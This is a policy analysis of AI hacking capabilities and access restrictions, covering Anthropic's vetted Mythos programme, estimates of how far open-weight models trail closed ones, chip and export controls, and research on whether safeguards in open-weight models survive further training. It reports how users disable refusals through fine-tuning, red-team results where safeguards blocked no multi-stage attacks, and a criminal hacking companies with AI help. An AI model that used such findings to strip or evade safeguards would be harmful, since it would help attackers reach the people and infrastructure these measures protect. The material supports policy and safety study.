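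Too many reports can also do damage. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner, according to VulnCheck. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

At the launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model, compared with $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers secure their software. More credits can help people write patches, but Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its progress.

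### Who gets in first

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency reportedly received access too.

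Choosing organisations this way makes sense because one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But a local hospital or a small security company had to wait for larger organisations to find and fix the flaws. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. By June it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

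Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI runs a similar trusted-access programme. It vets security researchers and organisations, then gives those it accepts a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which they can use to look for flaws, study malicious software and work out how attackers got in. Each company can earn money from a model it considers too dangerous for the public. Both can also affect competition between their customers, because a security firm without access may be unable to match what a rival with access finds.

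Anthropic opened its programme to smaller applicants on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with its other scheme for security professionals. Todd describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating attacks, studying malicious software and confirming flaws |
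| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks as well, though Anthropic still blocks ransomware and physical damage |
| Specialized Access | Verified organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The widest range of work, after Anthropic has reviewed the applicant with the US government |

A regional hospital can now apply, but existing Glasswing members move straight into the highest tier, so they keep their early advantage. The wider tiers also depend heavily on choosing the right people. In Anthropic's tests of multi-stage attacks, the Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as it did with no safeguards. Anthropic monitors these users for misuse, but anyone who took over an approved account could do a lot of harm before the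 company noticed.

Defenders can also lose their access suddenly. The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Meanwhile, defenders elsewhere had lost some of the preparation time that staged access was supposed to give them.

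### When the delay ends

Anthropic's first window of restricted access lasted nine weeks, until it announced on 9 June the public release of Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Fable 5 had filters that passed risky questions about cyber security and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A week before the announcement, the company had written that it did not have the safeguards such a release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. Anthropic admitted that the filters would also turn away some legitimate security work, so defenders outside the vetted programmes still had less help than those inside.

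Anthropic also predicted in early June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. About ten weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests, the model matched Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, but not at exploiting them.

Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers during the two-week delay, while its security partners tested the model. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios. Maintainers needed about two weeks, on average, to fix a single serious flaw from Mythos Preview. In the earlier example, a delay of that length would leave 85% of the vulnerable systems exposed. Two weeks may have been more useful for Z.ai's main aim, which was to test and strengthen its own safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3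 Flash, before those of the full model were due.

The available figures do not show whether defenders had done enough by the time Z.ai published the full weights. By 9 November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Early repairs may have helped keep that number low, but Todd quotes a security executive who points out that attackers choose flaws they can easily reach and profit from. The count also leaves out any flaw that attackers found with GLM-5.3 or another model.

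### Preparing before anything goes wrong

People often do not prepare for a danger until they have seen it do harm, and sometimes they do not prepare even then. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. To adapt to AI, governments, companies and the public would need to understand the danger, pay for a response and sometimes coordinate across borders, while the technology kept changing.

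Kapoor and Narayanan add that restriction is politically easier than preparation. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but making hospitals, schools and utilities safer takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They think the US government finds this difficult, which makes restriction tempting even where resilience would work better. Restriction can then become a reason to put off preparing. If somebody discovers a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions fail, and the damage is greater because everyone relied on them.

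Glasswing shows that some organisations will prepare before a disaster when a developer can show them flaws in their own software. Developers have no equally convincing way to demonstrate a biological threat. A software company can release a patch within weeks, but a health ministry that wants vaccine factories and stockpiles needs years of funding for an attack that may never come. Delaying access to a model by a few months therefore achieves much less against a new pathogen, unless governments start preparing well before a model can help someone make one.

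A temporary restriction also needs a way to end. Z.ai announced a date, so everyone knew they had two weeks, whether or not that was enough. Anthropic said it would release models like Mythos once it had strong enough safeguards. This condition suits the danger better than a fixed date, but Anthropic decides when it is met and also sells the exclusive access. It still offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations.

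## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

A company can keep a capability restricted only until another developer publishes a model that has it. The open-closed gap is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it, and it largely determines how long society has to prepare. Recent estimates range from three to ten months. If organisations repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, as in the earlier example, 25% of the systems are still vulnerable after a four-month gap and 9% after a seven-month gap.

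### Tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by giving them 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* involved finding and exploiting software flaws, breaking codes, and taking compiled programs apart to see how they work. Eighteen tasks required only a technical background, while eight required at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

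GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had earlier found a gap of six to ten months in internal tests it ran on open-weight models from January to September 2025.

AISI also tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the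 best closed models for hacking.

The open-weight models cost much less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts achieve little if they all stall at the same step. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

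AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not optimise its set-up for them. It has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, so it treats the attacks as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked a hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going. Nobody defends the simulated networks, so the results do not show how any of these models would do against a well-defended company.

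The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same four-month gap for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, using its own tests. Across all subjects, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, soon replaced GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model. It scored 32% on CAISI's test of building software exploits, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

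By October, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that it was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

Outside cyber security, the broadest estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

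| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, internal tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–5 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
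| Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |

Some of these differences arise because the groups measure the gap differently. AISI measures it on the day an open-weight model is released, when the gap is shortest. For its general index, Epoch AI averages the gap over every day in the period. If a new open-weight model came out every three months and each matched a closed model from four months earlier, the gap would be four months on release day, almost seven just before the next release, and five and a half on average.

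Epoch AI also counts an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly worse than the other model's. It recalculates both models' scores many times from random samples of the test results, and the open-weight model must score higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher actual score, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six.

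The choice of test matters even more. When CAISI ran SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it was well below the older Opus 4.6.

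Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too short, partly because it suspects that open-weight developers train their models towards public tests more aggressively than closed developers do. Another reason is that closed developers do not always release their best models, so an outsider may compare an open-weight model with one that the closed developer has already surpassed.

All of these estimates also describe past gaps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before those jumps, so its result could not show how long an open-weight developer would need to match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 may reflect the jumps, but Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the longer estimate does not prove the gap widened over the summer.

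AISI's results suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's general index suggests a slight widening. A forum analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach a series of scores on one machine-learning test, but its author warns that it extrapolates from very little data. There is no good evidence yet of a steady trend in either direction, though every estimate in the table is below a year.

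For a lot of misuse, the relevant gap is how long open models take to become good enough, not how far they trail the frontier. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, despite basic mistakes such as editing his CV on a server he was attacking from. Uren thought that by June 2026 the man could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on a user's own machine. Nobody has tested this, but if Uren is right, open models became capable of routine hacking about seven months after closed ones. Uren concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models from criminals. This is persuasive for abilities that are already half a year old, but restricting a new ability can still give defenders months to make repairs.

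### How a shortage of chips turns into months

A developer with less computing power than the leader reaches each level of capability later. Suppose a follower uses the same methods as the leader but has k times less compute, and both multiply their effective compute by G each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

T = ln k / ln G

years. The growth rates given earlier suggest a value for G. Spending on frontier training grows about 3.5-fold a year, a dollar buys 49% more chip performance, and better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold. Multiplying these gives a G of about 15.6.

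| Follower's compute | Delay |
|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 3 months |
| A fifth | 7 months |
| A tenth | 10 months |
| A twenty-fifth | 14 months |
| A hundredth | 20 months |

A government would have to square a follower's compute disadvantage to double its delay. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute is seven months behind, and extending that to fourteen months means cutting its compute to a twenty-fifth of the leader's. Chip controls delay followers even less when algorithms improve faster. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only seven months behind.

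Chinese developers seem to be at a greater disadvantage than their delay suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, used about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released almost six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the general index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Over those months, ordinary algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 at the threefold yearly rate, or 3 at the tenfold rate, which leaves a factor of roughly four to seven unexplained. Epoch AI marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and training towards public tests may have raised Kimi's score, so the unexplained factor could be much smaller.

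Developers without access to a restricted capability can partly catch up through their own research. Rethink Priorities estimated that independent discovery took about six months for GPT-3. If it still takes that long, it could produce gaps like today's even if nobody copied anything. Chinese laboratories have used more efficient algorithms and model designs to work around their shortage of chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

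A developer can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Anyone with enough chips and skill could try the same with GLM-5.2's weights, which were already public. A government that watched only for large new training runs might miss a sudden improvement in a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

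### How much distillation explains

US officials think distillation explains much of Chinese developers' progress. Three US agencies accused Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens. That is far fewer than the trillions used in the main phase of training, but a model can learn much more per token from a stronger model's worked answers than from ordinary web pages.

Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

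The timing would have allowed Z.ai to copy GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 54 days before GLM-5.2 came out. However, a close copy should have similar abilities, and in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 both at building exploits and on PortBench. Z.ai could still have copied part of what the American models can do. A model that had learned to imitate good answers without learning the skill behind them would do well on familiar tests and badly on new ones, as GLM-5.2 did. But a model trained towards public tests would show the same pattern.

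Mythos offers a better test, because Anthropic's vetting and filters would have made it hard for Z.ai to collect large numbers of its answers about hacking. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 still matched Mythos 5 at finding known software flaws. Z.ai may have used answers from GPT-5.5 or other public models, but it probably didn't get that result by copying Mythos directly.

Experts disagree about how much distillation helps. Nathan Lambert thinks people overstate the effect, while Epoch AI estimated that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold. If the true factor is three, the formula implies that distillation saves about five months. Closed developers could then roughly double a five-month gap by stopping distillation completely, but no company that sells a model's answers can do that. Z.ai could help settle the dispute by training the same model with and without a rival's outputs,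 but it has little reason to publish the result.

Theft would shorten the gap far more. Somebody who stole a model's weights would have its abilities immediately, without having to train a model. The general public would get those abilities only if the thief published or sold the weights.

### Whether anyone chooses to publish

The gap also depends on whether a developer that has caught up publishes its weights. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models, but it released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own interface. On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark scored about the same as Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. If Meta had published the weights, the gap on that index would have shrunk to about two months.

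Most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 came from a few Chinese companies, so a change of policy in one country could lengthen the gap considerably. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was a small step in that direction. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for holding back weights.

The Chinese government has not settled its policy on open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that many observers took the line about open source as a commitment to open weights. Webster reads the speech as part of an old habit of insisting on development and security together, even where they conflict.

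### Uranium and encryption

Governments have tried to stop dangerous technologies from spreading before, with very different results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later, nine countries have them.

Nuclear weapons spread slowly even though the knowledge of how to build them got out. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within three years they had a credible design. To build it, they would have needed plutonium, which takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant to make. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide, and international inspectors track the material. Many countries that could have built a bomb also chose not to because of treaties and military alliances.

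Making strong encryption software requires no scarce ingredient. In the early 1990s the US government treated such software as a munition, and companies could generally export only versions with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. By then Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had been circulating abroad for years. MIT Press printed its source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and readers in other countries could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

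The export controls delayed strong encryption in many commercial products, but they mostly harmed ordinary users. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force connections to many websites to use the weak export-grade keys that the sites still supported. Governments that restrict AI models could make a similar mistake if they kept useful models from hospitals and small companies while criminals downloaded copies elsewhere.

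AI resembles uranium at some stages and encryption at others.

| Stage | What an actor needs | Closer precedent | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Products that few factories can make | Uranium | The number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling |
| Training | Thousands of chips and skilled staff | Uranium | Post-training can add abilities to a model that is already public |
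| Published weights | A download | Encryption | Large models need costly hardware to run |
| Use | A few chips or a hosting account | Encryption for one task, uranium for thousands at once | Smaller models keep getting better |

A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but an AI capability has no comparable limit. This is the main difference between the two, and Toner illustrates it with the image of shrinking uranium. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so restricting chips may keep a capability from small groups for only about that long.

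Published model weights are the closest equivalent to the book of PGP code. They are also only numbers, which people can store and copy anywhere. But PGP ran on an ordinary computer, while running GLM-5.2 privately takes about eight advanced chips. The need for chips stops some people from running the model for a time and limits how many attacks the others can run.

### Where governments can still act

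In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The stages in the table suggest where those chokepoints may be.

Chips remain the strongest candidate. US controls limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. But the controls did not stop DeepSeek from building competitive models, as Chatham House points out. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that they can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. An article in Just Security likewise says that controls may buy time, but probably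 cannot decide who leads once developers worldwide build on one another's published models. These judgements fit the formula, in which even a large compute disadvantage causes a delay of months.

A delay of months can still be useful. A shortage of chips also limits large-scale attacks that use published models, but it does not limit brief misuse on a rented machine.

Governments can also control weights before anyone publishes them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Perkins Coie notes that it did not cover open-weight models. The threshold would also have been too high to cover the models that mattered most for diffusion, since Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a seventeenth as many calculations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule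 in May 2025. In June 2026 the department controlled access instead, barring foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

Extending such licences to open weights would in practice end open publication, because a developer cannot check who downloads a file that anyone may copy. Another article in Just Security objects that this would weaken American open-source AI without greatly reducing the danger from abroad, and that export rules do little about misuse at home.

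American courts might also object. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the source code of an encryption program was speech under the First Amendment. People can read source code and learn from it, which is harder to do with model weights, since they are billions of numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech too, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case they are.

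After a model is published, governments can still pressure the companies that host it. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order in 2026 that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, as well as trade restrictions on Moonshot. Such an order would make the models less convenient for American businesses, but a criminal could still rent a server in another country or buy the hardware to run them. The order would therefore probably affect law-abiding users most.

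A narrower rule could require hosting and cloud companies to know their customers and report suspicious use. It would apply where users depend on another company's computers, and it would leave the weights available to researchers and hospitals. The US government proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking, but the proposal never took effect. A reporting rule would still miss people who own their chips, and it would cover fewer attackers each year as capable models became small enough to run on ordinary computers.

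### China's draft controls

The Chinese government has more direct influence over the gap than the US government does, because Chinese companies publish most of the best open weights. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports that the ministry cited misuse as one of its reasons and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

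China's draft export controls sort technologies into a prohibited list and a restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited list includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Companies could still export technologies on the restricted list if they followed the rules.

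The draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could go on using Chinese models that way. The controls would apply when a company deployed a model containing restricted technology abroad. The June order in the United States did nearly the opposite, treating use of a model over the internet as an export. The Chinese approach makes some sense for preventing misuse, since a company that keeps the weights can still monitor its users and close their accounts.

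The draft treats open-weight models more leniently. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so nobody would need permission to pass on GLM-5.2. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. The draft therefore appears to place the decision just before a model's first release, the last point at which anyone can restrict it. The effect depends largely on whether officials would use the simplified licence to test for dangerous abilities or would approve nearly every application.

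AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Commercial and diplomatic interests favour keeping access open, because cheap open models have won Chinese companies many customers abroad. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters must already register some transfers while they wait for the final rules.

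A licence that took three months to obtain would lengthen the gap by about as much as halving a developer's computing power, but only if no company outside China published an equally capable model in the meantime.

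## Whether openly released models can be made to keep their safeguards

Licences, delays and chip controls would matter much less if openly released models kept their safeguards. A developer could then release a model that helped a hospital and refused a terrorist, no matter how many people had copies. The main argument for restricting open release would no longer apply, and society would have much less misuse to prepare for. People would still argue about who decides what a model refuses and who can afford to run it.

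Trained refusals do not last because they change how a model responds without removing what it has learned. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough further training can undo any safeguard. Developers can therefore only try to make removal slow and expensive.

Casper and colleagues report that users have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to harmless work. They add that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones.

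### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it, which is harder than switching off a refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this with biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A filter searched the training documents for suspicious terms and let more than 90% through. The strict version removed the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to return some harmless documents to the later part of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

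On one version of a hazardous-biology test, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no measurable loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model, and they resisted such training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

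That is a large improvement on a very low starting point. The 300 million tokens equal about 0.05% of the amount of text used to train the models, and Casper and colleagues note that further training on this scale may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien's team used a research dataset covering fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, which cost over $200,000 to make together with related datasets and tests. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much harder.

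Filtering also fails when someone supplies the information later. The filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could find such a text. In 2025 the researchers thought this mattered little, because a person with the right paper could read it without a model's help.

O'Brien (2026), the paper's lead author, now worries in a forum post that it was too optimistic about filtering. He wrote it with the chatbots of 2025 in mind, but AI agents now help him enormously, even with programming he knows how to do himself. An agent might similarly help somebody who has the right papers but cannot put them to use. He expects strict filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

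Filtering training data works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for behaviour such as toxic language, according to Casper and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while abusive output does not depend on any particular fact. Results differ even in science. OpenAI found one method of filtering ineffective for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one filter worked and another did not.

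### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods aim to prevent misuse of a model that has already learned something dangerous. "Unlearning" aims to erase the knowledge. A related method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal signals when a forbidden topic comes up.

Researchers who propose ways to make safeguards last often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these methods, the best survive only several hundred training steps, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues explain that unlearning has tended to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the model was further trained on material unrelated to biology.

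Circuit breaking made up for one weakness of filtering. A model with both protections failed to answer questions about hazardous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined further training with text supplied in the prompt.

The most promising new result comes from building resistance into the model from the start. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them in an extra training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and measured how much medical text the model then needed to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data.

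| Protection, in a model with about 1 billion weights | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 tokens |
| Filtering individual words and word fragments | 230,000 tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression increased the text needed about twentyfold over filtering alone, compared with threefold in a model a ninth of the size. If that trend continued, the method would work best in the largest models, where it is most needed. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's training data, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of October 2026, is roughly 3,000 times larger than the largest model in the experiment. These figures also can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which scored answers to questions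 about a narrower subject.

A developer might avoid the problem by withholding the dangerous part of a model. Tse and colleagues describe work from July 2026 on training a model to keep selected abilities in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the published weights. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. The AI developer Thinking Machines writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is also studying whether it can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

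### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Dangerous biology depends partly on facts about particular organisms and procedures that a model does not need to write good software or translate a contract. Hacking is not as clearly separate from ordinary programming. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. Z.ai called GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which suggests that they grew out of better coding.

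In October 2026, Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping its general coding skill. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the exercises in which the model learned by trial and error. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

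Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. If failures were random, giving an attacker a second attempt would raise the success rate from 81% to 96%, though a model that lacks a particular skill will probably fail the same task again. The filtered and unfiltered versions both solved most of the tasks, so a harder test might show a larger difference. On this evidence, a developer can remove some of a model's hacking skill by leaving hacking material out of its training data, but most of the skill remains.

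Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. This standard is relative, like the moving baseline for marginal risk, so it allows each open-weight model to be more dangerous than the last, provided that a closed model is already as dangerous.

Biology is not perfectly separable either. In the largest *DETER* model, suppressing medicine also raised error on biology questions by about a seventh as much as on medical ones, and on general subjects by about a twenty-fifth as much. The closer a subject was to the target, the more the model's error rose. Defensive security is closer to hacking than biology is to medicine, so a filter strong enough to stop a hacker would probably make a model much worse at protecting software. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether a very capable model could work out dangerous biology from harmless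 science and whether larger models will need stricter filtering.

Removing hacking skill would also make a model less useful to defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on an open-weight model after the July break-in. For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. An open-weight developer could publish the filtered weights and offer the full model only to vetted defenders, but those defenders would again depend on the developer's approval.

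### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot make safeguards last can still test what its model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, by training versions of the model for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models.

According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add some new biological capability, and released it.

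The comparison with DeepSeek and Moonshot supports that decision, because an attacker could already download a model that gives similar help. But the best models also came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score, so the small addition raised a level that was already high.

The result also depends on how hard the developer tries. Someone with better data or a training method invented a year later may get more out of the same weights. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang wants developers to state beforehand what attacker they assume, including the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A reassuring result for a student with one computer and a month would not apply to a state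 weapons programme.

### Smaller and narrower models

A developer can publish a small model and keep its largest one closed. The small model usually has fewer dangerous abilities, so removing its refusals exposes less. This protection is temporary, since small models soon catch up with older frontier models. Once a small model reaches a dangerous level, publishing it is worse than publishing a large model with the same abilities, because far more people can run it privately.

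Safeguards might last longer in models trained only for narrow tasks. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, quoted in the discussion of O'Brien's post, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers had to train models on everything if the public sector would use them for specific tasks. A model that drafts letters about council tax, for example, doesn't need to be trained on virology. But much of the appeal of general models is that one system can do many jobs, so developers have little commercial reason to build hundreds of narrow ones.

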